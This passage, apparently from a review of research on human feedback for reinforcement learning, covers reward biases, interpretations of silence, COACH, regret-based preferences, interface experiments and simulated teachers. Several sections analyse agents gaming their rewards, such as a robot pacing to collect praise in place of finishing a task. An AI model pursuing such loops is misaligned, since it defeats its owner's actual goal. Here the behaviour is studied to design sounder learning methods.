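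On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still mostly getting things wrong, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they stopped giving negative rewards because the robot did not visibly react to them.

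People also gave rewards more often as training went on, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Participants said they did so because they saw their feedback working. Q-learning benefits more from early rewards, so people gave more feedback as it became less useful. Over the same period, many stopped clicking on objects because they correctly concluded that it made no difference.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a separate way to guide the robot's next action. In a second user study, learning improved significantly on several measures. This doesn't show that people's rewards became more accurate, since guidance also helps the robot directly by telling it what to try. In later work, giving people a separate button for encouragement did make them less likely to use the evaluation channel to encourage.

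### Praise for partial progress

A surplus of praise can do more than slow an agent down. Suppose the owner wants the robot to bring a dirty cup to the dishwasher. She gives it 1 point for every step towards the dishwasher, nothing for a step away, and 5 points for loading the cup, which ends the task. The robot is now next to the dishwasher. It can load the cup for 5 points, or it can step back for nothing, step forward again for 1 point, and keep doing this. With a discount rate of $\gamma$, stepping back and forth forever is worth

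$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 4.7 points, so the robot loads the cup. At $\gamma = 0.95$ it is 9.7 points, so the robot paces in front of the dishwasher forever. Giving more weight to future rewards therefore makes the robot perform worse.

The owner could prevent the pacing by deducting a point for each step back, or by rewarding only the loaded cup. Alternatively, the software could treat her points as comments on whether each action was right. Stepping forward and loading the cup are right, and stepping back isn't, so the robot gains nothing by pacing. TAMER avoids pacing because it uses only immediate approval.

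*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they give rewards and punishments. The researchers chose dogs because people know them well but seldom credit them with sophisticated reasoning. They asked 39 people recruited online to train 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. Each dog made a single move, and together the moves covered every possible step on the grid. After each move, the participant set a slider between a mild electric shock and a few treats, with "doing nothing" in the middle. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1.

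They then added up each person's feedback for a six-step loop in which a dog follows part of the path, then cuts back through the garden to where it started. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20 across all participants. A dog maximizing its reward could therefore keep repeating this loop and never enter the house. Most people apparently thought a dog would value such rewards, since 92% said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

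Seventeen people broadly praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 praised a dog for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so the dog could have collected rewards by walking back and forth. Most of these 17 had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task beforehand, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it. The remaining five followed no common pattern, and only one of them gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

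The second experiment tested whether people give different feedback to a dog that they can watch improve. Thirty-seven people trained one dog over eight simulated days, with its progress scripted by the researchers. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 people still gave it a positive total. The average total for all participants was 0.67. Rewards for correct steps shrank from the third day on but stayed positive, which suggests that some people were weaning the dog off rewards.

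The scripted dog walked the loop only once, and not in response to feedback. An owner whose dog kept repeating the loop might well stop praising it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) therefore added experiments in which people trained software that learned from them. Some of these learners maximised reward, while others treated feedback as information about the right action. Across all their experiments, people had a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments to communicate.

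People also seem to expect others to understand punishment as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. If so, the size of a penalty may be a poor guide to how much an outcome matters. An owner might give a robot the same mild "no" for scratching a table and for flooding a kitchen because she expects it to get the message either way.

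### What silence means

Trainers can also communicate by giving no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, object that earlier methods assumed all trainers give feedback the same way. In user studies for an earlier paper, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, people used various strategies. Some trainers stay silent when an action is right, and others when it is wrong.

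To interpret silence, the software needs to know how often a particular trainer comments on each kind of action. Let $p$ be the share of right actions that she praises and $q$ the share of wrong actions that she criticises. If she never mixes up the two buttons, each silence multiplies the odds that the action was right by

$$\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose an owner praises 20% of the robot's right actions and criticises 90% of its wrong ones. Her silence multiplies the odds that an action was right by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Her partner does the reverse, praising 90% of right actions and criticising 20% of wrong ones, so his silence divides the odds by 8. If the software pools the two and assumes they comment equally often, $p$ and $q$ are both 55% and silence appears to be uninformative, although it is strong evidence from either person alone.

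The software has to estimate these rates while also inferring which actions are right. It uses a standard statistical method called expectation maximisation, which starts with a guess. It then alternates between inferring the right actions from the trainer's estimated rates and re-estimating those rates by counting how often she praised the right actions, until the estimates settle. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique*, interpreting silence accurately made learning significantly faster.

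This is unreliable when the trainer stops paying attention. If the owner leaves the room, her silence no longer depends on what the robot does. Software that still uses her old rates will treat three unwatched repetitions of an action as evidence of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1, that the action was right. Silence was common among the Pac-Man volunteers, so misinterpreting it could affect much of the data.

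### Feedback that depends on the agent's usual behaviour

The smaller rewards in the second dog experiment could mean that people give less praise for something the dog already does well, or that they were getting bored. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, separated these explanations by testing whether the same action could earn praise from some people and punishment from others.

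In one experiment, people recruited online were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants first saw a "bad" dog walk straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoid them but take a detour, and a "good" dog take the shortest permitted route. Each participant then watched three walks and gave feedback from −50 to 50 after every step.

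In the third walk every dog was alright, so all participants judged the same first step. Only the first two walks differed between groups.

| First two walks | Third walk | Average feedback on its first step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. Boredom can't explain a change from praise to punishment, especially over only three walks. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, but the group whose dogs had improved differed significantly from both other groups.

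MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the **advantage** of an action. This is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in the same situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V(s)$ is its expected return if it behaves as usual from $s$ onward.

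Suppose leaving a clean cup in the sink is worth 0 to the owner, putting it on the counter 6, and putting it in the cupboard 10. If the robot nearly always leaves cups in the sink, putting one on the counter has an advantage of about 6, and the owner praises it. Once the robot nearly always uses the cupboard, putting a cup on the counter has an advantage of about −4, and the owner criticizes it. Praise for an action also fades as the action becomes a habit. If the robot chooses the cupboard half the time and the sink otherwise, the cupboard has an advantage of 5, but if it chooses the cupboard 90% of the time, the advantage is only 1.

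The experiment supports this only in part. A dog that was alright in all three walks behaved as usual, so its advantage was zero, yet people punished it by 18 points on average. The dog that had got worse should have received the harshest feedback, but it didn't. People may have compared each dog's behaviour with the goal as well as with its past behaviour, or lost patience with a dog that ignored two rounds of punishment.

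Software that treats such feedback as a fixed judgement can learn the wrong goal. If the owner scores the counter at 6 ten times early in training and at −4 ten times later, the average is 1. A reward model fitted to all 20 scores will rate the counter as a slightly good place for cups, even though by the end she criticised the robot every time it left one there.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, instead uses each judgement to change the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy $\pi$, and the trainer gives feedback $f$ after action $a$, the change is

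$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi$ is the direction to change $\theta$ to make the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for frequent actions receiving feedback more often.

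If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, this procedure leads to a policy that no small change could improve. It would also work for a stricter trainer, as long as she deducted the same amount from every action in a given situation. Such deductions cancel out on average, because the probabilities of the actions must add up to one and so can't all fall together. Punishing the steadily alright dog would therefore do no harm if people had been equally strict about its other options, but the experiment didn't measure whether they were.

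People can't see an agent's policy, so they have to estimate its usual behaviour from the actions they see. They seem to be good at this in simple cases. In the second experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants rated the dog's ability after each day, and for a typical participant the correlation between these ratings and the dog's actual error rate had a magnitude of 0.93.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified version of TAMER in a small grid world. A program supplied three kinds of feedback, and they ran each algorithm with each kind of feedback 99 times.

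| Feedback from the program | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only for reaching the goal, and penalties for forbidden squares | Worked well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly, unless each signal also affected earlier actions |
| Praise for each correct action | Did poorly, because it avoided finishing in order to collect more praise | Worked best | Worked nearly as well |
| The advantage over the agent's current behaviour | Learned slowly, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Worked best |

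COACH's success with the third kind of feedback is unsurprising, because the program gave exactly the feedback that COACH assumes. The table shows more clearly how badly a method can do when its assumption about the trainer is wrong.

Praise can have the opposite of its intended effect. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first gave many rapid rewards for staying, which added up to a large signal. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still in front of both objects, they gave it a single reward, and it drove forward. TAMER predicts how much approval each action will receive, and the single reward was so much smaller than predicted that the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for driving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

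COACH learned five behaviours on the same robot, each in under two minutes, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave smaller rewards as the robot improved, so this shows what COACH can do with an expert rather than a non-expert. COACH produces only a policy, so if an owner moved house, her robot would have no learned reward function to use to work out new behaviour in the new kitchen.

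### Judging outcomes or decisions

A person comparing two clips may likewise judge how well the agent acted instead of how much it achieved. The usual choice model assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contrasts this with a model based on **regret**, the amount by which the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

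$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(R + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $R$ is the total reward in the clip and $V^*$ is the return that the agent could get from a given situation if it behaved perfectly from then on. A clip with no regret contains no mistakes. The probability of choosing a clip follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the negative of each clip's regret in place of its return.

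Suppose the household robot loses 1 point per step to encourage it to return to its charger as quickly as possible. In both clips it starts five steps from the charger, so its best possible total is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the charger and ends up three steps away. In the other it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends up seven steps away.

| | Towards the charger | Away from the charger |
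|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible return afterwards | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

According to the summed-reward model, the owner has no preference between the clips. According to the regret model, she picks the first one 98% of the time, which seems much more plausible.

The two models can also predict opposite choices. Suppose reaching the charger earns 10 points. In one clip, the robot starts one step away, stands still for a moment and then docks, for a total reward of 8 and a regret of 1. In a second clip, it starts five steps away and takes two steps straight towards the charger, for a total reward of −2 and a regret of 0. A person who compares total rewards will almost certainly choose the first clip, while a person who compares regret will choose the second 73% of the time.

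The researchers collected human preferences in a task without chance events to see which model fitted them better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports that regret was the better model. Regret may not fit equally well in tasks where people find it harder to identify the best behaviour.

If people do judge by regret, their comparisons also contain information that the summed-reward model can't use. When clips are the same length, software that assumes summed reward can't determine whether the robot loses or gains a point per step. A robot that loses a point per step will hurry to its charger, while one that gains a point will avoid the charger so as not to end the task. Under the regret model, the owner's choices reveal which goal she has. If her goal takes away a point per step, she chooses the clip with movement towards the charger 98%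 of the time. If it adds a point per step, neither clip contains a mistake, so she chooses each half the time.

The regret model requires more from both the software and the person. To calculate regret, the software has to find the best behaviour for each candidate reward function, and the person has to know what the best behaviour would have been. Suppose the robot can't climb the step in the hall and has to turn away from the charger to go around it. An owner who thinks the robot can climb the step will see two moves in the wrong direction, and software that accounts for the step will misinterpret her choice. Skalse and Abate showed that the standard models can't tolerate this kind of false belief.

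Many projects interpret real people's answers as comparisons of total reward. If those people actually judge by regret, the software learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats this shortfall as the reward. In the charger example, a step towards the charger has a shortfall of 0. A step away has a shortfall of 2, because the step itself loses one point and undoing it loses another. A robot given rewards of 0 and −2 for these steps still goes to its charger.

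But comparisons don't determine which reward counts as zero, and a poor choice of zero can bring the loop back. If the software sets every reward 1.5 points too high, a step towards the charger earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Each round trip then earns 1 point, so with little or no discounting the robot can collect more by pacing up and down than by docking. The virtual dogs had the same problem, because in both cases the software adds up signals that people meant as judgements of individual actions.

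### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to change how people answer instead of changing the choice model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways of getting people to give answers that fit either summed reward or regret.

Researchers have tested three ways to get people to follow a chosen preference model when they compare clips. The first is to show people the information they need to apply the model, such as the total reward in each clip. The researchers present this only as a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that feedback is supposed to reveal. The second is to teach people the model before they start comparing clips. The third is to change the wording of the question. Asking which robot achieved more draws attention to outcomes, while asking which robot made better decisions draws attention to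 mistakes. Changing the question also brought answers closer to either model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

Training people and changing how questions are worded take few resources and could work outside the laboratory, since neither requires knowing the true reward function. These methods matter most for agents that act over many steps. Most chatbot training treats each answer as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between the two preference models.

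A better fit between people's choices and the choice model can improve the learned goal if people change only how they express their intention, not the intention itself. Suppose the owner wants the robot to charge quickly but has been choosing the clip in which it ends up closer to the charger, regardless of where it started. If she learns to judge the robot's decisions instead, her choices will better reflect what she wants. According to *Influencing Humans*, earlier work found that the learned reward function gets closer to the intended one as the choice model gets closer to how people choose.

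However, people's answers can fit the model better and still convey less about the goal. An owner who learned to compare total rewards perfectly would have no preference between the clip in which the robot moves towards its charger and the one in which it moves away. Her answers would match the summed-reward model exactly, but the software could no longer learn from them which way the robot should go. Training people to judge by regret would avoid this particular problem.

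Training may also teach people to ignore things they care about. Suppose the owner prefers a slower clip because the robot doesn't scrape the skirting board in it. If she is trained to count only wasted steps, she will start choosing the faster clip. Her answers become more consistent and easier to predict, but the robot learns to scrape the skirting board.

Training people to give feedback may help them express their goals, or it may replace part of those goals. Researchers who assign the goal can detect a replacement by comparing the learned reward function with the assigned one. When people have their own goals, researchers can't tell from a better fit to their answers which effect training had. A fairer test would have people choose what they want before they are trained, then judge the finished agents without knowing which ones learned from answers given after training.

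## Experiments comparing interfaces and types of feedback

One interface can be better than another because people find it easier, it collects more information per minute, or the agent ends up with a better policy. These advantages don't always go together. Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers on human feedback, note that people benefit from expressive ways to convey what they want, while software needs signals it can learn from. An owner may like explaining to her robot how she wants the kitchen kept, but she might teach it more by comparing clips for ten minutes.

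### Measuring the reliability of each feedback type

Ghosal and colleagues measured $\beta$, the reliability coefficient in the choice model, separately for each feedback type. They gave people a reward function to judge by, collected their feedback, and found the $\beta$ that made the feedback most likely.

For comparisons, the result has a simple interpretation. The logarithm of the probability of picking clip $c$ is $\beta R(c) - \log\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R(c')}$. Adding this up over all the answers and setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

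$$\sum_i R(c_i) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_\beta[R_i]$$

The left side is the total return of the clips the person picked. The right side is the average total for a Boltzmann-rational person with that $\beta$. Suppose the owner answers ten comparisons, each between a clip with a return of 1 and a clip with a return of 0, and picks the better one eight times. The $\beta$ that gives an 80% chance of picking the better clip is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. She then steers the robot with an awkward controller and makes the better of two moves six times out of ten. If the better move is again worth 1 point more, her $\beta$ for steering is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Software that assumes $\beta = 1$ for both will give too much weight to her steering and too little to her comparisons.

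Seven people took part in the experiment. Ghosal and colleagues do not state whether any of them had training in machine learning. The participants steered a marker across a grid of coloured squares, while an on-screen legend showed the points for each colour, and then compared pairs of finished routes. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how many steps of each route were on each colour.

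Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The software estimated $\beta$ from the feedback on four functions and then tried to infer the fifth. For demonstrations, the estimated $\beta$ led to significantly better inferred goals than the usual value of 1. For comparisons it made no significant difference, because people answered them almost perfectly. Assuming the same reliability for both types of feedback can therefore make the inferred goal worse when one type is much harder to give. The experiment can't show that comparisons are generally easier than demonstrations, since the researchers built that difference into the interface.

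Measuring $\beta$ can also help when people's errors are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who was short-sighted and judged an experience mostly by its high points. They scored the inferred goals by how much reward an agent would lose by following them, from 0 for no loss to 1 for an agent no better than random. The loss was 0.37 with $\beta = 1$, 0.11 with the measured value, and 0.05 with a perfect model of both biases. A lower $\beta$ stops the software from treating biased behaviour as strong evidence, though it doesn't correct the bias. Measuring $\beta$ failed for a demonstrator who was too optimistic about what would happen. The measured value then changed from one reward function to another, so a value from one task was a poor guide to the next.

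### When a comparison conveys more than a demonstration

A demonstration usually conveys more information than a comparison because the person chooses it from many possible behaviors. Having that many options is a disadvantage when the person often makes mistakes.

Suppose the robot needs to learn whether cups belong on the upper or lower shelf. The right shelf is worth 1 to the owner and the wrong one −1. In a demonstration, she could also leave the cup in any of eight other places, each worth 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, she puts it on the right shelf 16% of the time, on the wrong shelf 6% of the time and somewhere else 78% of the time, so most of her demonstrations reveal nothing about the shelves. If the robot instead shows her one clip for each shelf, she picks the right one 73% of the time, and every answer is informative.

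With $\beta = 5$, she demonstrates the right shelf 95% of the time, so this disadvantage nearly disappears. A demonstration can then have an advantage, because it can reveal something that the software's questions don't cover. If the owner cares about the cushions and not the cups, the robot learns nothing from a comparison of two shelves, but it might learn what she cares about from a demonstration of the whole job.

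The assumed $\beta$ also affects which kind of feedback the software requests. Measuring $\beta$ helped more when the software could choose which of the seven participants' demonstrations and comparisons to learn from than when it had only demonstrations. If the software assumes $\beta = 1$ for both types of feedback, it can overrate demonstrations and keep choosing them.

Guessing low when $\beta$ is unknown is safer for interpreting answers, but it can lead the software to ask the wrong questions. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable ($\beta = 10$) and demonstrations almost random ($\beta = 0.1$). Software that assumed $\beta = 1$ for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and correcting this mattered mainly for the choice of questions. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the popular approach of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons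 won't suit everyone.

These results concern information per answer, and a type of feedback that conveys less per answer could still convey more per minute. Ghosal and colleagues did not include the time or effort each answer takes, which they list as future work. In their game, a demonstration lasted about four seconds at most once it had started, while people could study a comparison for as long as they liked.

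### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets the person choose which clips to compare, whereas in ordinary comparisons the software chooses two clips. The interface arranges the agent's recent clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The person clicks on part of the chart to select a group of clips, selects a second group, removes any clips that don't belong, and picks the better group. Lines across the chart show which clips the person has already compared and which comparisons the software suggests.

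Suppose the owner compares two groups of clips, five in which the robot puts cups away and eight in which it leaves them on the table, and prefers the first group. The software pairs clips from the two groups until each clip has appeared at least once, so one decision produces eight labels. When the researchers tried using every possible pair, which would give 40 labels here, the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

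Ten people used both interfaces for 21 minutes each to teach the simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. All of them had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, so none were non-experts.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' ratings | Easier to use | More efficient and more useful |
| Labels in the same time | 100 (for reference) | 187 |
| Labels that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
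| Average true reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |

The person who trained the best agent found the group interface more mentally demanding than ordinary comparisons. An interface can therefore be harder to use and still produce good results, at least for experts with half an hour of training on it.

The gain in information is hard to determine from the number of labels because the errors aren't independent. One wrong decision about two large groups can produce several wrong labels at once. If the errors were independent, the value of $n$ labels with error rate $e$ would grow as $n(1-2e)^2$, and the group interface would have collected about twice as much information per minute. The group interface also produced more wrong labels in total, about 20 for every 13 from pairs.

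The evidence that the group interface produces better policies is weaker still. It produced the better agent in seven of the ten sessions. If the interfaces were equally good, there would still be a 17% chance of it producing the better agent in at least seven. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically significant.

To find the source of the group interface's advantage, they also had a program answer the questions and gave each method the same number of labels. Groups suggested by the software then led to worse agents than pairs did. Groups that the program picked itself did slightly but not significantly better than pairs, but it picked them using the clips' true returns, whereas a person has to find useful groups by eye. The group interface's main advantage may therefore be that it produces more labels, rather than more informative ones.

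The researchers also used the interface to teach tasks that had no ready-made reward function. A simulated two-legged robot learned to do the splits after 40 minutes of feedback, and the one-legged robot learned a double backflip after 34. These demonstrations had no control group that used pairs, and they did not establish whether non-experts could do the same.

### Mixing feedback types

Different kinds of feedback could make up for each other's weaknesses. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents software for testing this with people. In its interface, a person can score a clip with a slider, drag several clips into order, correct an action, demonstrate the task or mark features that matter. The software records all of these in a common format, so researchers can switch types of feedback on and off and train a reward model on any combination.

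Combining types of feedback requires deciding what each signal means. The software can treat a correction as a comparison in which the person prefers the corrected behaviour, and a demonstration as behaviour with the highest possible reward. These conversions are convenient but can hide mistakes. Suppose the owner takes over the robot's arm to keep a glass upright and breaks a vase. The software would record that she prefers the path that broke the vase. If $\beta$ were measured separately for corrections, the software would treat such comparisons as less reliable than ones she made by watching two clips.

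Few experiments have compared many types of feedback in the same people. Metz and colleagues cite a study by Koert and co-authors (2020), in which 20 participants taught a robot through several input channels in a simulated kitchen and a sorting task. Their input improved the robot's performance, but not every type of feedback was intuitive, and ignoring people's feedback could frustrate them. Bıyık and co-authors (2020) studied which questions to ask people, in an experiment with 27 participants. They found that choosing questions to reduce the software's uncertainty worked well, although a similar approach had not always worked well for Christiano and colleagues.

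The quality of feedback also depends on the task, the stage of training, and the person's knowledge, personality and effort. An experiment can vary the task, but effort is harder to separate from other factors. A tired owner may answer carelessly because the clips are long, because she has already seen a hundred of them, or because the robot has stopped improving. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Kompatscher and colleagues varied the length of the clips, compared interfaces with and without a "can't tell" button, or reported how mistakes changed over a session. Their results therefore don't show when the extra errors in a longer session outweigh the benefit of more labels.

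### Whether people can tell that their feedback helped

Feedback can make an agent worse. People can reject a change if they notice that it did, but they have to judge the new policy from a few examples of its behaviour. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people make this judgement, using 280 online participants who were not domain experts.

The participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a small grid with patches of lava. They knew the scoring, such as 4 points for a blue ball and −3 for stepping into lava, so the goal was the researchers' rather than their own. After each game they replaced any moves they disagreed with. The software then offered an update, which was whichever of several ready-made policies best matched all their corrections so far. This happened five times.

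One group received every update automatically. Of these updates, 74% raised the agent's score on the board the person had just corrected, but only 65% raised its average score over 18 boards. The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

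When an update lowered the average score, people who saw the corrected board again rejected the update only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. Solomon and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. Another cause may be that the software chose each update because it matched the corrections on that board, so the new policy may really have been better there. People who saw the corrected board were the best judges of which policy did better on it. Similarly, an owner who corrects her robot in the kitchen and then watches it there can correctly see that it has improved but miss that it now drops things in the hall.

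Overall, people were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of demonstration. Those who saw the corrected board agreed most strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. But the people who saw the largest difference made better decisions. Their final agents scored 9.8 on average, compared with 9.0 for people who saw random boards and 8.1 for those whose updates were automatic.

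The gap between 42% and 73% is large, but the published significance levels overstate the certainty of the evidence. The main test appears to treat each decision as an independent observation, even though each person made several.

Using this method outside the experiment would be difficult. The software used the true scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference in scores. If the goal exists only in the owner's head, the software has to use its reward model instead, which may contain the mistake she needs to find. Even with the true scores, the board with the largest difference can be unrepresentative. Suppose the new policy scores 1 point less on 17 boards and 5 points more on the last one. It is worse by about 0.7 points on average, but the person would see only the board on which it does better. The software could show several boards, or include the average score if it had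 a way to calculate it.

### A robot that explains what it is unsure of

Software can also direct a person's attention before she gives feedback. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot arm that learns from demonstrations to carry a coffee cup across a table. A demonstrator concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot then can't tell whether she doesn't mind the distance or was too busy to control it.

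Their choice model gives each feature of the task its own reliability:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

For each feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is its total along the path, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently she attends to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects her behaviour. If she pays no attention to the laptop, $\beta_i$ is zero for that feature, and her demonstrations look the same however much she cares about it. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore won't reveal how much she cares.

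The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If the cup passes 10, 45, 20 and 60 centimetres from the laptop but always stays about 5 centimetres above the table, the demonstrator was probably controlling the height and not the distance. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the software compares each feature's spread with the spread produced by simulated demonstrators who did or did not pursue that feature. In settings with irrelevant objects, a language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the remaining uncertain feature, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations.

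The software assigns the new demonstrations a high $\beta_i$ for the feature that the robot named and a low one for everything else. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations, so each set mainly informs the part of the goal that the person was attending to.

Merker and colleagues tested the explanations on a physical robot arm with 12 people, who had moderate experience operating robots. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current policy, and after an explanation that named the uncertain feature. The researchers measured how much the extra demonstrations changed the quality of the inferred goal. They scored each goal by the true reward of the paths that ranked highest under it, normalised by the difference in reward between the best and worst paths in a test set.

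| What the person received before demonstrating | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| An explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |

The explanations did significantly better than either alternative. Watching the robot's behaviour was no better than receiving no guidance, which suggests that people couldn't easily work out from one performance what the robot had misunderstood. But the differences were small, at about 4% of the range. The software also applied the special weighting only after an explanation, so part of the improvement may come from weighting the demonstrations differently for each feature, even if people moved the arm much as before.

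The experiment also made the explanations more helpful than they might be in a home. The researchers told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. Its explanation therefore reminded people of a goal they already had. An owner who has never thought about her laptop might take the same explanation as a hint that she should keep cups away from it. Her next demonstrations would then consistently do so, and the robot would infer a preference that it had suggested itself.

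## Tests with simulated teachers

Most papers that propose a new algorithm for learning from comparisons test it with a simulated teacher instead of people. This program calculates each clip's return from a reward function hidden from the agent and picks the clip with the higher return, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. Researchers use simulated teachers partly because people would take much longer to provide the labels. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested one algorithm on three simulated robots with nine kinds of error at four error rates, and ran every combination five times. Each run used 1,000 labels for two of the robots and 4,000 for the third, for a total of over a million labels. At four seconds per label, people would have needed about 1,200 hours.

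With a simulated teacher, researchers also know the goal, so they can measure how far the agent misses it. They choose the teacher's error rate too, so they can raise it from 10% to 20% and change nothing else. Christiano and colleagues used error-free labels from a program as a benchmark for their contractors. But a simulated teacher makes only the mistakes its programmers thought to include.

### The teachers of B-Pref

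The usual set of simulated teachers comes from B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and co-authors published in 2021. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula. For two clips of $H$ steps, with rewards $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ at step $t$, the teacher picks clip 1 with probability

$$P(\text{clip 1}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r^1_t\right)+\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r^2_t\right)}$$

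As before, $\beta$ describes how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. Here $\gamma$ sets how much weight the teacher gives to earlier steps in a clip. At $\gamma = 1$ every step counts equally, and at lower values the early steps count for less than the last ones. A perfect teacher has $\gamma = 1$ and an infinite $\beta$. Each of the other teachers differs from the perfect teacher in one way.

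| Teacher | What it does differently |
|---|---|
| Random | Has a limited $\beta$, so it errs mostly when the two returns are close |
| Short-sighted | Has a $\gamma$ below 1, so it judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Mistaken | Reverses its answer at a fixed rate, such as 10%, whatever the clips show |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Indifferent | Answers "tie" if the returns are close enough |

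Suppose the household robot puts away three cups in the first step of a three-step clip and then stands idle. In another clip, it stands idle until the last step, when it puts away two cups. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first clip scores 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the second scores 2, so the short-sighted teacher picks the second. The skipping teacher never gives a wrong answer, but it may give hardly any answers early in training, when the agent earns little reward.

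According to Li and colleagues, B-Pref's experiments showed that an error rate of only 10% made agents perform poorly. *Residual Reward Models* reports a similar result for a simulated arm pressing a button. An agent trained with the true reward always succeeded. A standard method that learned from comparisons succeeded 16% of the time when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers, and 2% when the teacher reversed 15%.

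This is much worse than random error would suggest. If the number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate, an error rate of 10% should raise it by about 56%, and a rate of 15% should roughly double it. That rule assumes a fixed set of questions, but as Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, errors in the reward model change the policy during training, and the policy determines which clips the teacher sees next. If the arm never gets near the button, its clips reveal little about pressing it, however accurately the teacher labels them. The mistaken teacher also errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. Each error on an obvious pair greatly distorts the reward model unless the choice model allows for random answers, as that of Christiano and colleagues does.

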